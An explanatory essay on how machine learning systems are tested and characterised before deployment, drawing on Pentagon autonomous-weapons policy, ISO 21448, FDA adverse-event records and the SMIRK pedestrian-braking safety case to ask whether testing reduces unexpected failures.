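# Training, characterising and testing machine learning systems before fielding, and whether this reduces unexpected failures

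## The claim and the engineering practice behind it

Testing a system before fielding (deploying) it means measuring and describing how it behaves before people depend on it in real use, where its errors have consequences. Engineers of aircraft, medical devices and weapons have worked this way for decades. Many of them, along with regulators and defence officials, believe the same practice will keep machine learning systems from failing unexpectedly. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on how machine learning differs from the kinds of engineering where the practice developed.

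### What a learned model is

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting numbers to data rather than from rules that someone wrote. The programmer of an anti-lock brake writes instructions for what should happen when a wheel starts to lock, and a reviewer can check them against the requirement. Nobody knows how to write equivalent instructions for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, so engineers collect many images, pay people to label the ones that contain pedestrians, and let a training procedure search for a program that reproduces the labels.

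That program is usually a neural network, a long calculation that turns the pixels of an image into a prediction. It contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, the parameters. Training starts from more or less random parameters. The procedure runs the network on some labelled images, scores the predictions with a loss function (a formula that gives a larger number for a worse error), and nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the score. It repeats this many thousands of times. In symbols, training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss

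L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

as small as possible, where xᵢ is one of n training images, yᵢ is its label, f_θ(xᵢ) is the network's prediction and ℓ is the loss on that one image.

The formula has no term for the images the model will process after deployment. A committee of the US national science academies pointed out in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) that even a loss of zero on the training data would guarantee nothing about new images. Mathematicians have proved bounds on the loss for new data, but the proofs rely on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

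Other kinds of training use a different score. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, and training favours the ones that earned more reward. Developers of a language model first train it to predict the next word across a large body of text, then train it further on particular tasks. The designers still choose the data and the score, but they do not write the resulting behaviour themselves.

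The National Academies committee described the data as the specification of a learned component, because the training examples replace the written statement of what a component must do in traditional design. This specification is always incomplete, since no team can collect every combination of inputs that a car's cameras and laser scanners might deliver. Designers rely on a kind of smoothness between the examples, meaning that an input between two training examples should get a response between their two labels. Some learning algorithms do not behave this way. A model can also fit its examples in a way nobody intended. The committee mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

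No single line of code causes such a fault, so an engineer cannot find it by reading the code. Mathematical proof helps only a little, because the methods that can certify a network against certain narrow classes of tampering with its input do not, in the committee's judgement, scale to large networks. Engineers therefore check a learned model mostly by testing it, and they rely on tests more than they would in most conventional engineering.

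### The practice that engineers already had

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Examples include aircraft flight controls, radiation therapy machines and nuclear shutdown systems. Engineers who build these systems define risk as a combination of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is. They call a system safe when its risk is below the tolerable risk, which is the level society accepts in the given context.

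Tolerable risk is a social judgement that varies with use and over time. The National Academies committee observed that the tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military service, and that the Wright brothers accepted far more danger than any airline passenger would today. Accepting too much risk gets people hurt, but accepting too little stops useful inventions from being developed.

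Engineers follow a fairly standard sequence to get below that level. They begin with hazard analysis, listing the ways the system could cause harm and tracing each one to its possible causes. They estimate likelihood and severity, and devise a safeguard for every risk they identify. They then turn the safeguards into written requirements, including how to test each one. They design and build the system only after these requirements are written. Testing, certification and monitoring in service come later.

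How strict these practices must be depends on the stakes. Many industries grade a safety function by its safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 (least critical) to 4 (most critical). In the committee's examples, traffic lights at a junction might need SIL 1, while an airliner's electronic flight controls would need SIL 4. A higher level typically means more redundancy, tighter limits on design and operation, and more rigorous testing.

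Engineers often draw the process as a letter V, hence the name V-model. The left arm runs down from requirements for the whole system to the detailed design of its parts. Implementation is at the bottom. The right arm runs up through tests of the parts, then of the assembled system, and each stage of testing checks the stage of design opposite it. Engineers put a great deal of effort into the early stages because an error in the requirements costs far more to fix when it is found late.

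The right arm of the V involves two kinds of check: verification, which establishes that a system meets its specification, and validation, which establishes that it serves its intended purpose safely. If the specification for a braking system omits wet roads, the brakes could pass verification, but a proper validation should still reject them. In many industries the developer then assembles the results into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The stated use matters because, as the National Academies committee noted, the approach succeeds only when the system operates in environments similar to those its designers considered.

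Much of this practice's authority comes from commercial aviation. The committee put the fatality risk for commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights, or about one in nine million. At that rate, a person who took one flight every day could expect to go roughly 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

The record is extraordinary, but we cannot tell from the figure how much of the safety came from testing, because airlines also have trained crews, duplicate hardware, scheduled maintenance and independent investigation of accidents.

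The link is even harder to establish for software. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a US National Research Council study of ordinary, hand-written software, found a pervasive lack of evidence about how often and how badly software failed, whether particular development methods made it more dependable, and what certification schemes achieved. It recommended that developers state explicitly what they claim for a product and support the claim with evidence about the product itself, because following a respected process was not enough on its own. It also regarded testing as indispensable but rarely sufficient by itself to justify a claim of very high dependability. So when the older discipline was applied to machine learning, it had an excellent record in aviation, but there was little evidence about which of its practices were responsible.

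Learned models pose problems for the discipline that hand-written software did not. The National Academies committee compared an error rate of 5 percent, which it described as excellent on a well-known image recognition benchmark, with safety standards under which critical subsystems can reach failure rates below one in a billion. The comparison is rough, because benchmark errors are counted per image and safety targets usually per hour of operation, and one misread image need not cause an accident if the rest of the system compensates. But the difference in units is not enough to explain the gap, and the committee thought it essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone. Many current safety standards do not directly address machine learning, and a few forbid some uses of it. The committee's most important finding was that machine learning researchers and safety engineers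 have different methods, standards and cultures, and barely talk to each other.

### The claim as its holders state it

The US military has written the claim into policy. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has chosen. Not all of these weapons contain a learned model. For those that use AI, the directive requires testing to show that the AI is robust according to its design requirements.

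The directive requires every such weapon to undergo rigorous verification and validation and realistic testing, both during development and under operational conditions. The Department expects these measures, together with training and doctrine, to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapons will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". It also expects the weapons to be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. This is a form of tolerable risk, since "minimise" here means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission.

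Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the policy previously referred to measures that would "ensure" these results, and called the new phrase a softer requirement. However, the directive's section on testing still uses the stronger verb, giving the purpose of the tests as "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated.

The directive may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to issue an updated one, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The 2023 text was still in force in late July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, described the update as pending. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, responded to the order by writing to the defence secretary about the risks that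 a hasty revision would pose to American service members and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would mitigate those risks if the new rules compressed testing. His worry makes sense only if less testing means more failures, which is the same claim in reverse.

Pentagon test officials have expressed more confidence. In a guidebook on the developmental testing of autonomous systems, the Department of Defense (2025) predicted that programmes applying its recommended practices would have systems "primed for successful operational T&E [test and evaluation] and operational employment".

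The most carefully argued version comes from the National Academies committee, which did not think existing practice would carry over unchanged. It proposed rebuilding the V-model around data:

- On the left arm, engineers divide the operating domain (the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work) into a catalogue of scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing. For each scenario they decide how much training data each learned component needs and what variety the data must contain. Trial runs help here, because they show how quickly accuracy improves as data accumulate.
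- At the point of the V, they collect the data and train the components. Where an error would do more harm, they aim for a lower error rate.
- On the right arm, a separate team, with data that it specified and gathered independently, measures performance scenario by scenario. It also looks for reliance on irrelevant clues like the snow behind the bears.

This is much more demanding than the usual practice of reporting a single average score. A model can have a good average score while doing badly in rare situations, which are where many serious accidents happen. The committee still had a major reservation, because the validity of the results depends on assumptions about what the system will encounter, and some of those assumptions cannot be checked before deployment. It also found that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards. It holds that the right kind of testing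 would bring these systems closer to the reliability of older ones, and that most developers have yet to do it.

### The argument in numbered form

Put together, these statements suggest an argument with four premises.

1. **The tests resemble the field.** The inputs, users and conditions in testing are close enough to those of real use for behaviour in one to predict behaviour in the other. (Engineers call a mismatch between the two sets of data distribution shift.)
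2. **There is enough testing.** The testers examine enough cases to find the failures that matter, including rare ones.
3. **The tested system is the one that operates.** Nobody changes the model, or the equipment and procedures around it, in ways that make the results out of date.
4. **The results decide its release.** Someone with the power to hold back, restrict or repair the system acts on what the testers found.

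**Conclusion:** The field shows fewer unexpected failures than it would with less testing.

An unexpected failure is harmful or unwanted behaviour whose kind or frequency the testers' description of the system did not predict.

Each premise has a counterpart in the Department of Defense directive, which suggests that its drafters had something like this argument in mind. The requirement to test under realistic conditions and against adaptive adversaries corresponds to the first premise. The second corresponds to the requirement to test to a standard consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. The directive gives no figure for this standard and leaves an under secretary to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The third premise corresponds to a rule that changes made after initial operational testing must also be tested appropriately.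 The fourth corresponds to the rule that two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve many autonomous weapons before fielding, although the directive exempts several classes of weapon and allows the deputy secretary to waive the review for urgent military need.

Testing can still help when the premises hold only partly. Tests that resemble the field imperfectly can expose some faults, and a modest amount of testing will usually catch the common ones. Testing helps much less when a premise fails outright. If nobody acts on the results, for example, even excellent testing leaves the same faults in the fielded system and can at most warn its users.

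The conclusion is that a system will have fewer unexpected failures than it would have had with less testing. Supporting this requires a comparison with the same system, or a very similar one, that went into use after less testing, and organisations seldom create that comparison on purpose. A system's failure record alone is not enough, because a low failure rate may have other causes. A self-driving car may have a clean record because it keeps to easy roads, and a medical device may have one because hospitals seldom report its errors. A well-tested system may also fail often, yet it might have failed far more without the testing.

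Better records would help show whether testing prevents failures. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law and set up a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The same year's Pentagon budget request proposed cutting the operational test office's budget by two-thirds. To learn from such a repository whether testing had prevented any failures, an analyst would also need to know how much each system had been tested and what its testers had predicted.

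## What counts as an unexpected failure

As defined earlier, a failure is unexpected only relative to a prediction about its kind or frequency. For a machine learning model, that prediction belongs in the model's characterisation, a measured description of where the model should work, how well it works there, and how and when it errs.

Suppose a hospital buys a program that looks for tumours in mammograms, and the developer's tests showed that it misses 5 of every 100 tumours. Each miss is an error, meaning a wrong output, and some misses will harm patients. But the hospital should expect this error rate and can plan for it, perhaps by asking a radiologist to read every scan as well. If the program instead misses 20 of the first 100 tumours, the developer's description was wrong, and so was any plan that relied on it.

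Chance makes unexpected failures slightly harder to identify. A program with a true miss rate of 5 percent would still miss 8 or more tumours in about one in eight batches of 100 tumours, so 8 misses would be weak evidence of a problem. It would miss 20 or more in only about one batch in ten million. The 5 percent figure is itself an estimate from a limited test, so a useful characterisation gives a range.

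The prediction can also fail for a group of patients even when the total number of misses is as predicted. Suppose 10 of the 100 tumours are in women with dense breast tissue, and all 5 misses are among those 10. The program then misses half the tumours in that group. If the misses were distributed at random, the odds against this would be about 300,000 to one. Any woman in the group who relied on the overall miss rate of 5% would have been badly misled.

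All these examples are surprises of rate, meaning that the developer had listed the failure but it happened more often than predicted, overall or for some group. A surprise of kind is a failure that nobody had listed, such as the program reading the wrong patient's scan.

An accident is an event that causes harm, whether or not anyone expected it. A well-described system can have accidents at the rate its developer predicted, and a system can run for years without any even if it was badly described. Unexpected failures are also not necessarily rare. Aircraft designers expect engines to fail occasionally and plan for it, while a failure that nobody listed may happen every day.

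Under this definition, a developer could avoid surprises of kind by listing only a vague failure such as "may misread images". A listed failure should count as predicted only if the description is specific enough for someone to design a test or a safeguard around it. Testing can also reduce unexpected failures without reducing failures overall. If the developer of the mammogram program corrects the stated miss rate from 5 percent to 20 percent, later misses stop being unexpected, although the program misses as many tumours as before. The correction is still useful because the hospital can now add a second reader or stop using the program. Anyone measuring the benefits of testing should therefore count both unexpected failures and total failures.

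### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022), covers vehicles that behave dangerously without having a fault, because the specification left something out or the technology is not good enough. For example, the specification might omit an uncommon road sign, or a sensor's range might be too short. ISO noted that these problems are particularly relevant to machine learning. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults, such as a component that breaks or software that departs from its design.

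The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead the vehicle to behave hazardously. This gives four areas, shown here with invented examples for an automatic emergency brake.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | The car ahead stops, and the brake responds correctly | An odd-looking trailer that nobody tested, which the brake would handle well |
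| **Hazardous** | Low sun blinds the camera, as the developer has recorded | A certain road sign looks like a vehicle to the software, and nobody has noticed |

Testing is meant to shrink the unknown hazardous area by moving scenarios out of it. ISO gives the example of an emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes hard on a motorway. This is an unknown hazardous scenario until someone observes it. Once a test drive exposes it, the developer can estimate how often it happens and how much harm it could do, and then change the software, restrict where the brake operates, or accept the risk if it is low enough. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, also describes validation as a search that turns unknown hazardous scenarios into known ones.

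*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) points out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not the risk they pose. A smaller area therefore does not necessarily mean a safer car, because removing a hundred very rare scenarios may reduce risk less than removing one that drivers meet every week.

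Developers cannot write tests for scenarios they have not thought of, so the standard relies on sampling. They test the vehicle across a representative range of conditions, partly by randomly varying the details of scenarios, and use the results to argue that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptably low. The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating this risk, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of research on generating test scenarios. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the standard's aim as reducing unknown unsafe situations "as much as possible with an acceptable level of effort".

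The four areas describe surprises of kind well but surprises of rate less well. A surprise of kind is an unknown hazardous scenario that turns up in the field, whereas a scenario whose frequency the developer has badly underestimated still counts as known. The standard still requires the developer to check that known hazardous scenarios are rare enough, so Reichenbächer and colleagues concluded that the developer must know how often they occur. They thought roadside observation was unlikely to be representative, so the figures would have to come from customers' cars. A carmaker with a large existing fleet can collect some of these figures before it releases a new system, but a newcomer can't.

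Some hazardous situations remain unknown after testing. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), a paper on the safety of automated driving, argues that developers cannot foresee every situation a vehicle will meet and must therefore monitor it in the field. ISO had reached a similar position by 2022, when it revised the 2019 version of the standard to add a clause on the period after release. Developers must define a monitoring process before release and reconsider their risk estimates if new hazards appear.

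### Hard cases

Misuse is the most common source of dispute. ISO's definition covers use that the manufacturer did not intend, including use that results from overconfidence in the system. For example, a driver might switch on a motorway function in a city, where the car fails to react to a stop sign, or fall asleep while using a hands-free system that needs supervision. The standard makes developers responsible for misuse they could reasonably foresee, but excludes deliberate abuse and cyberattacks. By the same reasoning, a failure caused by foreseeable misuse is unexpected if it is missing from the characterisation, and the developer cannot dismiss it by blaming the user.

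Deliberate attack is harder to exclude. ISO left it out partly because another standard covers cybersecurity. That division of work is sensible, but fielded systems still face attacks. In its directive on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon explicitly expects them to work against adaptive adversaries. So when an enemy causes a weapon to fail, the failure is unexpected if the testers did not predict it.

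A system can also meet novel objects inside its operating domain. A self-driving car's domain may be a particular city in dry weather, but no developer can list everything that might fall off a lorry there. The National Academies committee called such environments "open worlds" and argued that safety-critical systems need to detect novelty and respond cautiously, for instance by slowing down. If the car hits a sofa because its software does not recognise sofas, and the characterisation contains nothing about unfamiliar objects, the failure is a surprise of kind. If the developer had measured how often the car failed to avoid unfamiliar objects, and the collision was consistent with that rate, the failure would be expected even if the characterisation did not mention sofas.

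A failure that an engineer foresaw but no document recorded should count as unexpected, because the people who approved or used the system could act only on what they had been able to read. More testing would have helped little, however, because someone inside the company already knew about the problem. An investigator who classifies the case as a failure of testing will therefore recommend the wrong remedy.

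Unexpected behaviour counts as a failure if it was unwanted, even if it did no harm. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, described two reports that a hospital monitoring system had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. No patient suffered a severe outcome, but a repeat could kill someone. In a study of 266 safety events involving AI medical devices, summarised in Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, 16 percent involved harm to a patient and 66 percent were hazards with the potential for harm. Counting only injuries would therefore exclude most of the evidence. A surprising output that nobody objects to, such as a correct diagnosis that no doctor had considered, is not a failure.

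### What the records leave out

Most published counts of field failures come from recalls, adverse event reports and incident databases. These include only the failures that someone noticed, connected with the system and reported.

A 2025 study of AI medical devices shows how sparse such records can be. It examined all 691 devices on the AI list of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the agency had cleared for sale between September 1995 and July 2023. Only 36 of them had any reported adverse events, with 489 in total: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Some of the other 655 devices may have worked perfectly, while others may have had few users or failed without anyone telling the FDA.

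The same study found that the predictions are often missing as well. Only 24 percent of the FDA's public summaries gave a device's sensitivity, the share of true cases it detects, and only 6 percent listed potential risks to health. Manufacturers may have given the agency more information than the summaries contain. But an outside researcher who learns that a device has missed a tumour will usually have no published miss rate or list of risks to check it against, and so may be unable to tell whether the failure was unexpected.

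Babic and colleagues linked 943 of the reports, from 2010 to 2023, to a set of 823 AI devices, and found that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98 percent of those reports. Every report lacked the location of the event, and about a third lacked its date. Both reports filed as deaths concerned users of a blood glucose monitor, and the text of both indicated no link between the device and the death. In another case, a heart scan analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment, and the manufacturer traced the mistake to a human analyst, not the software. This mistake may still be a failure of the service as a whole, but it would be wrong to count it as an error by the model.

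Errors that are more frequent than expected are especially hard to detect in a system that predicts probabilities. Babic and colleagues imagined a device that estimates an 80 percent chance of disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 of them have it. No single prediction is clearly a malfunction, because a patient with an 80 percent chance of disease may still be healthy. The fault appears only when someone compares predictions with outcomes across all the patients, but doctors and patients report one case at a time. Errors concentrated in one group of patients are hard to detect for the same reason.

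Many events never reach the database. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* attributes this to staff who do not recognise that a device was involved, do not know how to report the event, or work in places where people seldom report anything. The FDA warns on its *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* page that the reports alone cannot establish how common an event is, because events are under-reported and the agency does not know how often people use each device. Recalls are an even narrower record, because a company or regulator must also decide to act. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that problems related to use triggered recalls most often.

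These gaps would matter less if they affected every system equally. They do not, because the number of failures on record is roughly a product:

recorded failures = amount of use × failure rate × share noticed × share reported

A company that watches its system closely raises the third term, and a conscientious one raises the fourth. For example, two fleets of cars might each drive ten million miles. The first has 20 crashes, and its on-board equipment detects and reports all of them. The second has 50 crashes, but its maker hears about only 15. The first fleet appears to have had a third more crashes, although it crashed less than half as often. Babic and colleagues raised the possibility that the devices that dominate the FDA's reports simply have more diligent makers.

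Real crash records have the same weakness. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, warns that manufacturers vary widely in their ability to record crashes and transmit the data, and that the maker of a privately owned car with driver assistance may not learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. The reporting rules also differ. NHTSA says operators of automated driving systems must report crashes above a certain level of property damage or injury, but crashes involving driver assistance must be reported only if someone died or was taken to hospital, an air bag went off, or the car hit a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. A crash that only dents a door can therefore be recorded for a driverless taxi but not for a car with driver assistance.

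This biases any attempt to learn from such records whether testing works. Developers who test thoroughly before release probably also monitor thoroughly afterwards, so their systems would tend to have more recorded failures than equally safe systems from careless developers. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argued that a fair comparison needs matching definitions of failure, a measure of how much opportunity each system had to fail, and similar operating conditions. Researchers can also concentrate on outcomes that are hard to overlook, such as deaths, though a manufacturer can be unaware of even these for a while. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes a fatal crash in San Antonio that Ford learned about from a social media post two weeks later.

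## Characterising a learned model before it is fielded

Few developers publish a full characterisation of a learned model. Swedish researchers and engineering firms did so for SMIRK, an automatic emergency brake they built to run in a driving simulator. Its safety case, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, gives the requirements, data and test results in enough detail for an outsider to check them.

SMIRK's radar looks for objects ahead and estimates the time to a collision. If that is under four seconds, a neural network searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian. A second network checks whether the image is too unlike the training images to trust, and a few hand-written rules check that the result is physically possible. If the detection passes these checks, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

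### From operating domain to requirements

The team first defined a deliberately small operating domain. SMIRK is meant for single-lane country roads with clear markings and open fields, in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h. The domain includes no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. It excludes rain, darkness, towns and people lying in the road.

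A statement like this helps only if the model receives only inputs from its domain, which *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) says the surrounding system has to ensure. A real car would therefore need to detect dusk or a second pedestrian and switch the function off. This is difficult because engineers describe the domain in terms like "clear daytime weather", while the network receives only pixel values. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the domain's boundaries in these two descriptions do not always match. It adds that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the domain. If so, keeping a model inside its domain will be hardest where learned models are most useful.

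The team then identified two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, which might kill someone, although the driver can still brake. It could also brake for something harmless, such as a traffic cone. The team called this ghost braking and noted that it can also be fatal, and that the driver has no chance to counteract it. From these hazards the team wrote numerical requirements for the pedestrian detector, including:

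- It finds at least 93 percent of pedestrians within 80 metres.
- It misses no more than 7 percent of those within 50 metres.
- It raises a false alarm in no more than 0.1 percent of images, again within 80 metres.
- In 99 percent of runs of five consecutive images, it misses a pedestrian no more than once.

The last requirement is there because consecutive misses are worse than isolated ones. At 70 km/h and ten images a second, the car travels about two metres between images, so a single miss takes up little of the distance the car needs to stop, but a run of misses uses it up.

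The 93 percent figure comes from a worked example by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, which sets out the University of York's method for assuring learned components. SMIRK's team adopted the figure and confirmed by trial that it suited their system, rather than deriving it from the number of collisions that would be tolerable.

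In a later account of the method, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) illustrate such a derivation with a stop-sign detector. They start with the number of signs that a careful human driver would miss in 1,000 miles and the number the car will pass in that distance. If the limit were one missed sign and the car passed 500, for example, it could miss 0.2 percent of them. They then consider how many video frames the car needs to recognise a sign, and how far away it must do so to stop comfortably. The resulting requirement is to detect the sign in 95 percent of frames within 80 metres. Several of these steps depend on assumptions about speed, brakes and roads, and Paterson and colleagues still list how to define precise safety metrics as an open question.

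### Data and training

The requirements determine what data the team needs. AMLAS requires data that is relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For SMIRK, relevance meant images taken from the position of the car's own camera. Completeness meant including pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres, at every speed up to a run, and sometimes partly out of view. Balance concerned the pedestrians' age and gender. Accuracy meant that the box labelling each pedestrian contained the whole person and was no more than 10 percent larger than necessary.

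Unbalanced or inaccurate data can make a model less reliable. Hawkins and colleagues mention a model for predicting acute kidney failure whose training data was 93.6 percent male, so its published accuracy might not hold for women. They also cite a study of eye disease in which three specialists labelled images first by majority vote and then by discussing their disagreements. The same model made 30 percent fewer errors with the second set of labels.

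SMIRK's team generated its images in the simulator, running 616 scenarios for each of eight human figures. They used three figures for training and two for their own tests, and reserved the other three (a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker) for verification by engineers who had not helped develop the model. The detector had therefore never processed an image of a child before verification. This is a harder test than setting aside a random sample of the images, which would put nearly identical pictures of the same person in both the training and test sets.

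The trained network gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score between 0 and 1, and SMIRK treats the object as a pedestrian if the score is above a cutoff. A lower cutoff means fewer misses but more false alarms. After training, the team chose a cutoff of 0.448, which kept false alarms within the limit on images from the development data.

### What to measure

The simplest result is that SMIRK's detector found the pedestrian in 97.9 percent of the verification images that contained one. As with the mammogram program, though, this average can hide a weak spot.

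Suppose a detector encounters 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 500 are partly hidden. It finds 9,400 of the 9,500 in plain view and 400 of the 500 hidden ones, or 98 percent overall. Yet it finds only 80 percent of the hidden pedestrians, and they account for half of its misses. The overall rate also depends on how many pedestrians are hidden. On a road where 30 percent are partly hidden, the same detector would find only 93 percent, and its miss rate would be more than three times the 2 percent the developer had predicted.

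SMIRK's results have the same pattern. The detector found only 84 percent of pedestrians who were entering or leaving the view at the edge of the camera image. This group made up 1,031 of the 208,884 verification images, or about 0.5 percent, so missing every one of them would have lowered the overall figure only to 97.5 percent. The detector missed 165 pedestrians in this group and 165 within 50 metres of the car. These are probably the same images, which would mean that every pedestrian it missed at close range was at the edge of the image.

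Children account for 97 percent of all the detector's misses, but nearly all of these children were more than 80 metres away, beyond the range the requirements cover. Error rates by group therefore need to be read together with the operating domain. The number of different human figures in the data also matters. The more than 200,000 images contain only three, so they are weak evidence about how the detector would perform with other people.

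#### Calibration

Many systems use a model's confidence as well as its answer. A car might slow down for a possible pedestrian and brake hard for a near-certain one. This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. To check, testers group the predictions by confidence and count how many in each group were correct. Here is an invented result for 1,000 detections:

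| Stated confidence | Detections | Correct | Observed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 570 | 95% | 0 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 100 | 40 | 40% | 20 points |

The detector is well calibrated when it is very sure and overconfident when it is less sure. An engineer who took the scores at face value would expect 60 real pedestrians in the bottom row, but there are only 40. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and gives more weight to groups with more predictions:

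ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b| = 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.05

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b and N is the total. The result means stated confidence is off by 5 percentage points on average.

A well-calibrated model can still be useless. About 97 percent of SMIRK's verification images contain a pedestrian, so a program that ignored the camera and always reported 97 percent confidence would be almost perfectly calibrated on them. Calibration can also be good on average but poor for one group, so testers should measure it separately for each group, as with error rates. None of SMIRK's ten performance and robustness requirements concerns calibration, and nobody should read its cutoff of 0.448 as a 44.8 percent chance of a pedestrian.

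#### Disturbed inputs and refusing to act

A characterisation should also report how performance changes as the inputs get worse. Paterson and colleagues describe a test in which engineers gradually add artificial fog to images of stop signs until the detector no longer meets its requirement. In their illustration, this happens at a fog level of 0.5. The engineers can then compare that level with the thickest fog they expect on the road. For some networks, a tool called DeepCert can prove that no fog below a given level will change the network's classification. The proof covers only the images in the verification set and only fog that matches the mathematical model.

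Testing one disturbance at a time is manageable, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Paterson and colleagues list six features for the stop-sign detector, including rain, glare and damage to the sign, with three or four levels each, which makes 1,728 combinations. They ask for data on every combination that could occur. Most of this work was unnecessary for SMIRK because its domain excludes bad weather.

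A model should not act on inputs that are too unfamiliar. SMIRK uses a second network to detect such inputs. It compresses and then reconstructs each image, and a poor reconstruction suggests that the image differs from the training data. SMIRK needed this filter because the detector alone raised 330 false alarms within 80 metres, about twice the permitted rate. The filter cut false alarms to 23 but raised misses from 210 to 2,972.

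Across all distances, 92 percent of the extra misses that came with the improvement were images of the construction worker, whom the filter had apparently treated as an anomaly. Rejecting an input was unsafe here because it meant failing to brake for a real person. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it also continues to ignore it. A characterisation should therefore state what happens when a model rejects an input, and how often it rejects inputs it should have accepted.

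The extra misses also affected whether SMIRK passed. The requirement quoted above allows more than one miss in at most 1 percent of five-image runs, but the team used a limit of 3 percent when reporting the results. With the filter on, SMIRK had more than one miss in 2.3 percent of runs, which is within the 3 percent limit but above the required 1 percent. The team concluded that SMIRK had met all its requirements.

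### AMLAS and readiness levels

SMIRK's team followed AMLAS throughout. The method has six stages, and each one produces documents that a reviewer can check:

| Stage | Main question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | What must the learned component do for the whole system to be safe? | Descriptions of the system and its domain; safety requirements for the component |
| 2. Requirements | What does that mean in measurable terms? | Performance and robustness targets; results of expert review or simulation |
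| 3. Data | What data do the targets call for? | Data requirements and reasons for them; separate sets for development, internal testing and verification; checks on each |
| 4. Learning | Is the model a reasonable choice, and does it pass the developers' own tests? | The model; a log of design decisions; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Does it meet the targets on data that had no part in its development? | Independent test results; sometimes mathematical proofs |
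| 6. Deployment | Do the results still hold inside the real system? | A log of assumptions; tests on the final hardware; plans for monitoring |

Each stage ends with a written argument that connects the evidence to a claim, and the six arguments together form a safety case for the component. If a later stage exposes a problem, the team returns to an earlier one. For instance, if the model performs poorly in fog, the team might add a new robustness requirement and more foggy images.

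The last two stages, verification and deployment, go beyond ordinary machine learning practice. Paterson and colleagues want the verification data to contain more difficult but realistic cases than would occur naturally, because this makes it better at exposing weaknesses. The average score then no longer estimates how often the model will fail in use, so to get that estimate the team has to weight the result for each condition by how common the condition is in the field. At deployment, the car's on-board computer may store the model's parameters less precisely than the developers' machines did, so the team should repeat the verification tests on that computer.

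Other teams have applied AMLAS to a program that recommends treatment for sepsis and to a wildfire alert system. Developers also applied it to a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, and once the tool was in use, they found hazards that they had not identified during design. In one, the tool correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue. This would count as a surprise of kind, although AMLAS also gave the developers a procedure for revising their hazard analysis. These cases are evidence that teams can carry out the method in practice, but they cannot show whether it reduces unexpected failures because they do not compare systems that went through AMLAS with similar systems that did not.

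NASA uses technology readiness levels to describe how mature a technology is. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapts them for learned models. A project starts at level 0 with an idea and some mathematics. It reaches level 4 when the team tries it on real data from a possible application, and at level 5 it passes from researchers to product developers. A project must pass a review to move up each level, and the reviewers change from fellow researchers to a wider group as the project gets closer to use. A system has the same level as its least mature part.

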